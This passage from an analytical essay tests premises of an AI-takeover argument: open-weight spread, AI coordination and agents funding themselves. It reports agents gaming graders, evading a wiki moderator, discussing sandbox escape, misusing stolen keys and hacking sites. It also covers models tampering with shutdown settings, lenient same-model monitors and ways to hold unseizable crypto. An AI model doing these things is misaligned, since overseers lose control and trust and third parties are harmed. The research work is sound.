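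### More capable or more widespread

Few people will need to train such a model themselves, because developers of open-weight models give theirs away. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed ones. A public closed model had first reached Kimi's score on a combined index of AI ability 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The gap changes with each release (Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out in November), and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Mozilla puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

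With a gap this short, a developer may control a dangerous ability for only a few months before anyone with suitable hardware can run a model that has it. Open-weight models can already do serious damage. In an offline test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

The strongest open-weight models are too large for a home computer. Many people use them through hosting companies, which can cut off a customer. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that one of these companies, Fireworks, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day. Somebody who rents or buys a server with eight H100s can run Kimi K2.6 without a hosting company, but such servers are expensive and most are in data centres.

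Much smaller models can run almost anywhere. A model with 26 billion parameters needs about 13 gigabytes of memory at four bits per parameter, which fits on one good gaming graphics card. Anthropic's researchers also ran one, slowly, across 15 cheap television boxes. Nobody could switch off all the machines that can hold a model of this size. But Nolan reports that in Anthropic's tests, such models completed individual steps of a long task but failed to carry them out in sequence.

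As of late 2026, an AI system cannot be both as capable as the best models and as widespread as a computer virus. The copies best able to run a business or plan a campaign depend on large data centres with known owners, while those that could hide on millions of household machines would struggle to do either. This is a problem for Karnofsky's second case, in which a single escaped system has to be capable enough to earn money and recruit people while running on whatever hardware it can find. A trillion-parameter open-weight model on a few rented servers comes closest to that case, but it would begin with hundreds or thousands of copies rather than millions.

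The balance also shifts over time because smaller models gradually reach any given level of ability. Anthropic's researchers estimated in October 2026 that a small model could match GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model, by the end of the year. Models in data centres improve too, so small copies on household machines would still face more capable and probably far more numerous AIs. That would protect people only if those AIs did not join the copies in acting against humans.

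## Whether AI systems would act together against humans

If the telephone company caught one agent stealing refunds, it would probably use AI to look for others. One model would read the agents' records, the bank's model would trace the money, and a security company's model would search for rented servers. Karnofsky's second premise is that many AI systems act together, including those doing this kind of defensive work. Hostile copies face a large and capable workforce if the defenders stay loyal. Otherwise, people lose the help they most need and may not find out that they have lost it.

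### What acting together requires

AI systems can make the same choice without coordinating, which would require them to adjust to one another. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents, all built on one model, started a joint programming project at the same moment. Eighteen of them gave their branch of the code the same name, though they had not adjusted to one another. Copies often make the same choice because they share weights and have read the same instructions, which is dangerous if the choice is a bad one.

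Coordination doesn't require messages, however. Anthropic also had between three and eight agents play rival sellers, each maximising its own profit. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they could message one another privately. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, they watched the public listings and matched one another's prices to the penny.

All these agents ran on Anthropic's models. Models from different developers don't share weights, although they learn from much of the same text and may behave in similar ways as a result.

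AI systems are coordinating against humans when they work together to keep people from stopping or correcting them. Most cooperation between AI systems is not directed against anyone. Agents that divide up a backlog of complaints, for example, are doing their job. If they agree to delete the complaints instead, they are misaligned, but the company can still stop them.

To act together against humans, AI systems would need a shared aim. This could be any result that each prefers to its present situation, such as being impossible to switch off, even if they want different futures. They would also need a way to communicate, such as private messages or a public page that all of them can see, and a way to tell whether to trust what they read there, since an invitation to revolt might come from a developer running a test. Finally, they would need a shared sense of when to act, because a premature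 attempt by a few would expose the rest.

AI systems would find it hard to time a joint attempt against humans. Suppose an agent gains *G* if the attempt succeeds and loses *L* if it fails. With a chance of success *p*, joining is worthwhile only if *p* × *G* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *L*, so *p* must be above *L* / (*G* + *L*). If *L* is nine times *G*, the agent must be more than 90 percent sure of success. The chance of success depends largely on how many others join, and each of them faces the same calculation. Copies of one model have an advantage, because a copy can expect another copy with the same evidence to make the same decision. But copies in different jobs see different evidence, and a developer can stage a false revolt to see which copies would join.

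### Whether rival AIs would check one another

Competing companies and rival governments own the AIs of 2026 and give them conflicting jobs. A bank's fraud model, for example, is meant to catch thieves, including AI agents that run on a competitor's model. Many people therefore expect a balance of power, in which other AIs would oppose any that plotted together.

Karnofsky replies that this balance fails if the AIs side with each other against humans. That is true, but it leaves open whether AIs with different owners and goals would have any reason to do so.

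AI systems with different goals could still act together against humans. For example, suppose people intend to shut down two systems, each of which values controlling some stock of resources at 100 and being shut down at 0. If the two overthrow people and toss a coin for the resources, each can expect 50 rather than 0. But people could offer one system resources it values at 60 for exposing the other, and it would do better to accept.

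Which alliances form depends on who can make believable promises. Two copies of one model may be able to predict each other well. An AI might doubt that people would keep their side of a deal once the danger had passed, and people might not trust the evidence it gave them. Models from different companies would have less of an advantage over humans in judging one another than copies would, so it is less safe to assume that they would form an alliance.

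Some AIs might also have the aims their developers intended, and would report a plot without a reward. Karnofsky excludes these AIs by supposing that humans consistently build systems that turn on humanity. His reply therefore answers people who rely on rivalry between hostile AIs, but not people who expect a good share of AIs to be loyal.

### Drexler's case against collusion

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argues that people can arrange AI systems so that even untrustworthy ones would fail to collude. He made this argument in his report *Reframing Superintelligence*, again in 2022, and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, an essay in his newsletter AI Prospects. The first two columns of the table below paraphrase his conditions, and the third compares them with how companies commonly use agents.

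| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when | Common practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Few have to take part | Many have to take part | Thousands of agents, though a small group can do harm |
| It works even if some refuse | A single refusal ruins it | Depends on whether anyone hears from the agent that refuses |
| The participants are alike | They differ in history and aims | Many copies of a few models |
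| Anyone can talk to anyone | Information follows a few fixed routes | Agents with email, internet access and shared files |
| They decide repeatedly and see one another's actions | Each makes one decision and sees little | Tasks that last for days, with saved notes |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack this knowledge | Models that learn from public text, including accounts of other agents |

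Drexler wants designers to have several different models compete to propose plans, have other models critique them, and let humans choose. Each model would answer one question at a time, with no memory of earlier ones and only the information it needed. The critics would succeed at their task by exposing false answers, so a model that lied could not depend on their silence. Drexler claims that such arrangements are possible and practical. If he is right, advanced AIs would not inevitably collude, but companies would still have to choose to build systems this way.

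So far, companies have mostly chosen to let AI agents communicate with each other and keep memories between tasks. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) reports that leading developers and start-ups are promoting tools that let agents use email and message boards and interact with other agents. An agent also has to remember earlier questions to manage an account for a week. Companies also rely heavily on the same few models. A telephone company, its bank and its security supplier might all rent copies of one developer's model, so what looks like three independent checks would be one model checking itself.

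Drexler's advice is easier to apply to AIs that monitor other AIs. A monitor can judge a single record without keeping a memory of it, and it can come from a different developer than the agent it watches. His argument is therefore strongest for monitors, which are also the systems whose defection would hurt people most.

His claim about numbers is less certain. Each additional plotter is another possible informer, but a larger group also makes it easier for a rebel to find enough allies for a coup, which is why autocrats tend to keep their inner circles small. Large numbers protect people only when one informer is enough to stop the plot.

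### Messages on a German wiki

In May 2026 OpenAI's agents began leaving messages for one another on DSEWiki, an old German site for software developers. The agents were doing web research tasks, apparently with a time limit, and they posted answers so that others could finish in time. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, dates the first posts to 24 May. A moderator deleted them on 2 June. Activity jumped on 16 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits over the following week. On 19 June they noticed that a moderator was deleting their pages and began making backup copies. Activity stopped on 22 June, except for a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

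ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that the agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a site that had been edited about 20 times in the previous decade. They signed the posts with 3,700 names they chose themselves, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, though one agent could have used several. Three posts used the word "swarm". In some posts, the agents discussed ways to escape the restricted environment OpenAI had put them in, or ways to impersonate the wiki's moderators.

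OpenAI confirmed the incident in September, after Reuters reported it, and called it a case of misalignment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*). Fortune (2026) then reported that researchers had found similar activity on 12 more websites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers were still finding new ones.

The agents' aim was modest. Each had a deadline, so answers that other agents had already found were useful, and posting an answer took little effort. The backup pages are more worrying, because the agents were then working around a human moderator who was removing their messages. Still, the moderator was an obstacle to a test score, and copying a page to keep an answer is very different from resisting shutdown, even if some of the same skills would be useful for both.

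### The message board behind the Hugging Face attack

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had a much better organised message board, inside an OpenAI repository for software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the incident from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra (whose estimates Karnofsky adapted) work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, a safety research group.

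OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart, and told each one to break into a test program through a particular flaw. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the programs. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found signs of others doing the same. They started the board on the evening of 8 July, two days after OpenAI erased an earlier one. About 1,200 agents joined it, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

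They wanted information about the test's automated grader. The reasoning they wrote out before acting shows that they expected the grader to read the record of their work and fail anyone who had cheated. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 were interested in the grader or its code. Hundreds of agents attacked another company partly in the hope of fooling this check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it.

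The agents shared an aim, because they all expected the same grader to stand in their way, and they could communicate through the board. At first they couldn't be sure who had written a message, since anyone could post under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had published keys for checking their signatures, and they had sent 429 signed messages. However, at least one agent followed a signed instruction without checking the signature.

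To coordinate timing, the agents developed calls to hold or veto an action, which sometimes worked. When one agent asked whether it should email a researcher for access to some data, another vetoed this as a form of deception, and the first complied. Another time, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and then went ahead. A few agents acted as managers. One sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that originated with it.

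Some agents ran experiments that could crash their environment and make them fail their task, because the results would help the group. Managers sometimes pressured agents to volunteer when those agents had little time left. Many volunteers expected to fail anyway, so the sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds. Still, the experiments gave the group information that no agent working alone could have obtained.

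Many agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. A few limited what they did, and at least one refused to take part. None alerted a human, and only between three and six considered it. If 1,200 agents had each decided independently, the absence of any report would suggest, at 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 400 would report such an attack. But about 95 percent of them ran on a single research model, so they were hardly independent. The rest ran on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also joined in. Drexler asks for much more variety than that. The agents also had no obvious way to reach a person, and few would have found the board if they had not already been looking for a way to cheat.

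### Whether training explains the cooperation

Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, thinks people have read too much into these incidents. In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), he says the agents did what their training had taught them and communicated because they were "rewarded for communicating with each other". He blames OpenAI's lax security. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, likewise calls the Hugging Face attack negligence.

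Good evidence supports Misra's explanation. According to Anderson in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI trains some agents to take instructions from a managing agent and believes this made them more willing to defer to others. OpenAI's technical report, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment when their proper tools did not work. An agent with both habits, given an impossible task and a message board full of suggestions, might do much of what happened in July without any loyalty to other AIs.

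If Misra is right, the incidents are weak evidence that machines naturally side with each other. But Karnofsky's argument does not depend on why they cooperate. Companies will probably keep training agents to work in teams, because teams can take on larger jobs, and agents trained this way will also learn to follow other agents. The problem extends beyond OpenAI. Anderson reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate between test runs that were supposed to be separate.

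Misra's explanation supports predicting cooperation only where it improves the agents' score, because they learned to cooperate for a better score. No test rewards them for overthrowing humanity. The danger would come from situations that resemble training, where the easiest way to succeed is to do something harmful together. Anderson thinks many copies could turn against humans at once in such a situation, even if none had secretly planned to.

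### Copies that fought one another

Copies of the same model do not necessarily share a goal. In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew that the others existed. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model it tested.

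The copies quickly concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, ran programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as a competitor's. Most runs with the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended when one copy locked the others out or never reached a settlement.

These copies fought because their instructions conflicted and they could not tell that the others meant no harm, even though copies of this kind might be expected to act together. The agents at OpenAI cooperated because they all had the same measure of success. This is somewhat encouraging for anyone who hopes to divide AI systems against one another, since the world's AIs have conflicting instructions far more often than they share a measure of success.

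That reassurance may not last, because 98 percent of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had first won by force. The copies worked out that they had conflicting orders, cleaned up the damage and often asked a human to decide. In several runs they decided for themselves by holding a contest for the fastest program. The copy working in Rust looked for rules that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losers accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. Nobody was harmed, but this is a small example of AIs settling a dispute among themselves to the detriment of the people they worked for.

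Claude models also vary in how well their copies pool what they know, which any large plot would require. Anthropic gave groups of four copies a decision to make, such as whom to hire, and divided the information so that the facts all four had pointed to the wrong answer. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 percent of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, although a single copy with all the facts was nearly always right.

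### Models that protected other models

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, tested whether AIs would side with one another against a shutdown. They gave models a chance to affect whether another AI agent was turned off, without telling them to protect it. AI Productivity's *Berkeley Study* reports that all seven models tested acted to protect the other agent. Google's Gemini 3 Flash tampered with the shutdown settings 99.7 percent of the time. The other six were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT 5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese models GLM 4.7, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V3.1.

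The 99.7 percent figure is for one model, and a model that intervened only occasionally would still count among the seven. The result is striking mainly because the models came from six developers in two countries. The balance-of-power objection depends on such models having different loyalties.

In Axios' account of the study, John Dickerson of Mozilla.ai suggests that the models, which learned from human writing, were imitating people's tendency to protect others. Peter Wallich of the Constellation Institute warns against treating the models as human and thinks it safer to say they are "just doing weird things". Researchers could test these explanations by replacing the other agent with an ordinary program. If a model protected the program just as often, it would have a general reluctance to shut things down, which has little to do with loyalty.

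A model that protects other agents could do harm even if it is only imitating people, because models from every developer learn from human writing and could all acquire the same tendency. But a model can protect another agent without coordinating with it. The other agent doesn't have to know it is being protected, and the model that intervenes has not agreed to do anything else. A monitor with this tendency might fail to report a dangerous agent even if the two had no plan to act together.

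### AIs that guard against other AIs

Wijk and colleagues found a mild form of this in their own investigation. They had too many transcripts to read, so they used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5 percent of the agents under investigation were running on the same model. The copies often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, the copy's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because the agent had approval from the other agents on the board.

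The investigators saw no outright lies, though they could not be sure they would have noticed any. They also write that they could not have done the work in the available time without AI. The behavior they describe looks more like poor judgment than betrayal, but it would be a serious weakness in a system meant to catch hostile copies. Anderson recommends that monitors always run on a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from a different family. The Berkeley result suggests that this may not fully solve the problem.

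Defence also depends on people. On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity that staff traced to an improvised message board. The staff on call decided not to stop the test. This human error came weeks before the attack and did not require any AI to change sides.

Anderson expects groups of agents to become more ambitious over time. An agent with a large goal is more likely to need help, so groups should tend to form around large goals. Import AI (2026), a newsletter on AI research, adds that agents with their own means of communication could more easily develop aims their developers never intended. Both are plausible, but the group that attacked Hugging Face kept to its original goal. Its members were still trying to pass their test after the group had grown from a few dozen agents to hundreds and gained control of some of another company's servers.

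The incidents of 2026 therefore support only part of Karnofsky's premise. AI agents cooperated in large numbers, without permission and at other people's expense, on tasks people had assigned them. His scenario of a rebellion spread throughout the economy requires AIs from different companies, with conflicting jobs, to abandon those jobs and work together against humans. Nobody has shown AIs doing this. In his other scenario, the copies of an escaped system need only cooperate with one another. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents did that, but on computers OpenAI was paying for.

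## Earning money and buying computing power

An AI system that runs on its operator's computers stops when the operator stops paying for them. Karnofsky's third premise is that AI systems gain resources that humans cannot withdraw. Money would be the most useful of these, because a system could use it to replace computers that people take away.

### Who can take it back

Whether a resource counts as an AI system's own depends on who can withdraw it, regardless of whose name is on the account. If the developer and the operator both found out what an agent was doing and tried to stop it, any resource the agent could still use the next day would count as its own.

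The money that the telephone company's agent pays out in refunds fails this test, even if no human looks at individual payments, because the company can close the account within minutes.

Suppose instead that the agent finds a password online and uses it to rent servers at a bakery's expense. Neither the telephone company nor the developer can cancel the bakery's cloud account, so the agent controls the servers for now, but the bakery can close the account once someone there notices the charges. Human criminals already steal computing power this way. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Experts warn AI gateways connected to Amazon Bedrock are being hijacked* that attackers have been taking over the gateways through which companies reach AI models on Amazon's cloud, and using them to mine cryptocurrency. Miners earn new coins by running calculations for a digital currency's network, which is very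 profitable when someone else pays for the computers.

A cryptocurrency wallet is harder to take away. It is essentially a secret number, called a private key, and whoever knows the key can spend the money. If the agent keeps its key on the telephone company's server, the company's engineers can probably read it there and empty the wallet themselves. To prevent this, the agent would need a machine the company doesn't control, or a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer chip designed so that even the machine's owner cannot see inside. In *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), Hu and Fangting describe agents that generate their keys in such an environment, so that not even the person who deployed them can extract the keys. (Their paper is a work of design fiction about a technical standard from 2035, but these agents already exist.)

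An agent could also rent a server with its own money under a false name. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technology, said of an AI in roughly this position, "They can't unplug you." The developer couldn't, because it can't cancel a contract it isn't party to. But the hosting company could close the server at any time, even over a complaint about spam, so the agent would have to avoid giving it a reason to investigate.

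Of these resources, only the wallet would survive everybody finding out about it, and a wallet cannot run a model.

### Agents that pay their own way

The fullest account of how an AI system might support itself comes from researchers in Singapore and at Berkeley. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, use that name for a persistent AI system that can keep itself running by acquiring and spending resources, without ongoing human involvement. Such an agent has four properties:

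- **Operational independence.** It can use tools, run programs and deal with online services without a human watching in real time.
- **Resource autonomy.** It can obtain and spend enough money or compute to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence.** It can move, copy itself or start again on other machines, so that no single party could easily shut it down alone.
- **Adaptive capability.** It can change its behaviour, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

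Few agents would acquire all four at once, so the paper arranges them in levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks with accounts and compute that a sponsor supplies | Ending the program or revoking its credentials |
| 2 | Hold money, spend it and earn enough to cover its costs | Shutting down the server or account it depends on, whatever its balance |
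| 3 | Set up new instances of itself and pass on its keys, instructions and memory | Removing instances faster than new ones appear |
| 4 | Test and install changes to its own strategies, tools and code | More than any one company or government can do alone |

Qu and colleagues argue that the parts needed for the fourth level already exist separately, and they call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility. They also accept that nobody has built a complete one yet and that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. Small errors early in a long job tend to grow because an agent builds on its own earlier output. Agents that rewrite their own instructions sometimes get worse at things they could do before.

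A self-sovereign agent doesn't have to be misaligned. The paper assumes that it pursues a goal its developer chose, such as making money, and that the developer may have released it on purpose. Its resources would still count as its own, because a developer who gives an agent a wallet and destroys every other copy of the key can't take the money back later.

It is less clear why a developer would do this. According to the paper, independence protects the business, since an agent that relies on no single platform can survive a suspended account or a change of policy. That justifies making an agent independent of platforms, but it is a poor reason to make it independent of its owner. The paper describes three ways an agent's copies could hold their earnings. They could share one wallet that the developer can also draw on, each could have its own wallet and pay part of any surplus to the developer,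 or each could keep everything it earns. According to the paper, developers would probably prefer the first two because they bring in money. The first also leaves all the money within the developer's reach. The third would appeal mainly to people running experiments or acting on ideology. Such people exist (Bitcoin began as an experiment by someone who then disappeared), but they usually start with less money than a company does.

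### The break-even condition

An agent reaches the second level when its income covers its costs. Over some period, such as a week, this means:

*expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + hosting + transaction fees + failed attempts*

The last term matters most for agents that often fail, as a calculation with real projects shows.

The Remote Labor Index tests how well AI agents do freelance work, using 240 projects that clients had paid professionals to do. The projects come from 23 fields, including software, architecture and video animation, and took the professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. They were worth $144,000 altogether, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, which is an average of $600 each. An agent succeeds at a project if human judges find its work at least as good as the professional's.

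In the latest round of tests, described in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, most models could spend up to $50 on each project. Suppose an agent spends the full $50 on each one, has no other costs, and receives the average fee when it succeeds and nothing when it fails.

| Success rate | Attempts for each success | Cost of those attempts | Profit or loss on a $600 fee |
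|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25% (GPT-5.5) | 16 | $800 | −$200 |
| 7% | 14.3 | $714 | −$114 |
| 8.33% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 12 | $600 | $0 |
| 10% | 10 | $500 | +$100 |

At Opus 4.8's success rate, the agent is paid for one project in twelve. Each project costs it $50, so it spends $600 for every fee it earns. An agent with a success rate two percentage points lower makes a net loss equal to a third of each fee, while a slightly better agent makes a profit.

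A better model can still lose more money. Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8 percent of projects, but it costs more per token, so the Center for AI Safety raised its spending limit to $150 per project. If it used the full $150 each time, it would spend about $950 for each success and earn $600. At the same success rate, it would break even if it spent about $95 per project.

These figures probably overstate costs. The spending limits were set high enough that most projects would not reach them, so the models usually spent less. An agent that spent an average of $30 per project and matched Opus 4.8's success rate would keep $240 of each fee. Some models are also much cheaper to run. Qu and colleagues cite the Chinese developer MiniMax, which reports that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour.

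The assumption about revenue is too optimistic, because a few large projects pull the average up. Scale AI, which helped to build the index, puts the median project at $200. An agent that succeeded mainly on smaller jobs might earn a third as much per success, and at $50 per attempt it would then need to succeed a quarter of the time to break even. It would also have to pay for what the testers supplied, such as a computer with more than 30 professional programs and, for some jobs, a powerful graphics chip.

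An agent that accepted only long, well-paid jobs of the kinds it does well could do far better than the average. On this index, success is no less likely on longer projects. Current models finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but fail at tasks a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music. Qu and colleagues similarly respond to the objection that self-funding is too difficult by arguing that an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, and not all the time.

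But the agent would have to know what it is good at, and models are poor judges of their own work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until it agreed with people about earlier models. The judge still passed 18.8 percent of Opus 4.8's projects, while human judges passed only 8.3 percent. An agent relying on such a judge would expect to earn about $113 from an average attempt but would actually earn $50. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured, so a client who opened the file would want a refund.

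### What agents have earned

When the Remote Labor Index was released, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. Qu and colleagues cite this figure as evidence of how far agents have to go, but the best success rate rose to 15.8 percent in less than eight months. If progress continues at that pace, arguments that assume agents are too incompetent to earn a living will soon be wrong.

Competition is a more lasting obstacle. The index measures whether work is good enough, but an agent must also find clients, who can use the same models themselves. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese business site's analysis of freelance platforms, reports that Upwork, a large freelance marketplace, acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was cutting into contracts worth $500 or less. The number of entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3 percent in the first half of the year, compared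 with 19.1 percent for the whole market. Contracts for work with generative AI grew by 90 percent in the first quarter, but the average payment per contract fell by 13 percent.

If anyone can rent a model, the price of work it does reliably should fall towards the cost of running the model. A self-funding agent that rents the model at the normal price would then make almost no profit, however capable the model is. To make money, it needs an advantage over its customers, such as cheaper compute, a better way of organising the work, or a willingness to do things they won't.

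Reported earnings so far are small or come from unusual sources. Qu and colleagues cite one developer's account of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If the agent's model cost a dollar an hour to run, a full week would cost $168, leaving about $32. At that rate, the agent would need more than five weeks to pay for another copy's first week. Nothing would be left over if income from the posts fell by a sixth, which might happen if a second copy published another 2,000 posts a week and competed for the same readers.

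Running a large model on rented hardware costs much more. A server with eight H100 chips, about the minimum for the trillion-parameter model Kimi K2.6, would cost roughly $4,000 a week if each chip rented for $3 an hour. Many copies of the model could share that server, but together they would have to earn twenty times the blog-writing agent's income.

Some agents have made money by issuing cryptocurrency tokens. In 2025, the BBC called Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social media account and a wallet, a "crypto millionaire". Agents on Spore.fun, launched in 2024, can also create successors. According to Hu and Fangting, each agent has its own wallet and social media accounts and issues a token to raise money for its running costs. Some lineages died out when the market lost interest, but others survived. The agents exploited quirks of the platform, and their descendants came to behave differently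 from one another.

Spore.fun shows that software can hold money, pay its own bills and reproduce without a person approving each step. It is much weaker evidence that agents can earn a steady income. The tokens are typically "meme coins", which have value only while speculators want them. Part of what attracts speculators is the novelty of AI agents with their own money, which would fade as such agents became common. Qu and colleagues consider these systems fragile because most have a single source of income, which a change in one platform's policy could end.

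Trading looks more promising because it needs no clients, but a trader has to beat other traders, many of whom now have AI too. Researchers have built many agents for trading shares and cryptocurrency, but a good week in a rising market is weak evidence of skill. When copies of one model trade, they also tend to spot the same opportunity at the same time, and their competing bids remove the profit.

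### Taking what they have not earned

An agent running on stolen compute can profit from almost any income. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent rewarded for revenue may gradually discover this. An agent built for honest work could drift into spam or fraud if those paid better, without anyone intending it. They think alignment training makes this drift less likely but cannot rule it out.

AI systems inside companies would have an even easier source of money. If each of the 100,000 copies of the telephone company's model diverted one dollar a week, they would take $5.2 million a year. Auditors might miss the individual amounts, but software can easily find the same unexplained dollar in thousands of accounts.

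No public case shows AI agents doing anything so organised. In the 2026 incidents, agents mostly took access to information they needed for tasks people had given them. Some of the agents linked to the German wiki collected access keys that people had accidentally left exposed online, and used them to get data from an FBI crime statistics site, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. The statistics were public and almost anyone could have obtained a key, but the agents used other people's keys to get around a restriction on automated visitors.

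Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI systems behave, found the same pattern on a larger scale. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, they examined tens of thousands of requests that AI agents had apparently sent through a free web security service. Since at least 6 March, the agents had been using the service to reach parts of the internet that they could not reach directly. One of the earliest was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics and tried a more elaborate method each time a simpler one failed. On three occasions in May and June, agents looking for ordinary data tried to break into the site that held it. The researchers found no sign that these attempts succeeded, and they traced two of them to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own.

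The most recent activity that Transluce found, in September, seemed to include failed attempts to break into a cryptocurrency exchange and to trade there (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). Of these incidents, this came closest to Karnofsky's third premise. The agents may have been trying to finish assigned tasks, as the other agents were when they broke rules, so we can't conclude that they wanted money of their own. The attempts came after OpenAI had announced stricter controls in August, but the evidence that OpenAI's agents were still active in September is weaker than the evidence for the earlier incidents.

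Agents that take other people's access to finish a data search treat getting past access restrictions as part of the task, a habit that a self-funding system would also need. Nobody has documented an agent keeping resources to use after its task ends, somewhere its developer can't reach them. An agent judged on one answer has no reason to save resources, but one whose task is to run a business for a year would have good reason to.

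### Where people can stop the money

*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) explains that banks ask for a passport or some other official document, and that card networks require a business to have a legal registration and a tax number. An AI agent has no legal status and therefore none of these, so it can get an account only by using forged or stolen papers or by having a person or company open one for it. Card payments also suit agents less well than people, because the typical minimum fee is 30 cents and an agent may want to pay only a tenth of a cent to ask a model one question.

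Cryptocurrency removes both obstacles. Any person or program can create an account and move money without registering, and transactions are hard to reverse, according to Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of the two technologies. They list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining them, but say researchers still need to work out which of these threats are realistic. A blockchain, the record of who owns what, is kept by thousands of computers that no single organisation controls. In 2016, stopping one rogue program on Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains, took a disputed change to the whole network's rules, according to Hu and Fangting.

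U.S. regulation reflects this structure. In 2013 the Treasury's financial crimes office decided that people who only use virtual currency are not money transmitters, but that businesses that exchange it are. Exchanges therefore have to watch for money laundering, while nobody checks who owns a wallet. A human thief mainly risks being caught when he exchanges his coins for the ordinary money he needs for expenses such as rent.

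An AI system might never need to pass an identity check, because it could earn and spend cryptocurrency. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) points out that Venice.ai sells the use of open-weight models for cryptocurrency without requiring an account. Other networks sell computing time in a similar way. But the system could then buy only from sellers who accept cryptocurrency, and clients who pay in it are a small part of the market for freelance work. Most of the data centres that could run a large population of copies belong to companies that want to know who their customers are.

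The currency an agent uses also affects how easily it could lose its money. Many people who pay with cryptocurrency use *stablecoins*, tokens designed to stay worth one dollar, but the companies that issue them can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet. Bitcoin has no issuer that could do this, but its price can fall by a fifth in a week, which could bankrupt an agent with narrow margins.

An agent could reduce its risk of losing all its money by spreading it across several accounts. Suppose it has ten accounts of equal size, and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being frozen within a year. The chance of losing all ten is about one in a thousand, but the agent should still expect to lose half its money, the same as with a single account. And if each account requires an identity check with a 5 percent chance of raising an alarm, the chance of raising at least one alarm by opening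 ten is about 40 percent.

The accounts are unlikely to be independent, so freezing one leaves the others untouched only until somebody finds the connection. An agent has to move money between them, and most blockchains keep a permanent public record of every transfer. An investigator who identifies one wallet can follow payments to the next, and an exchange or hosting company that the money eventually reaches can refuse it.

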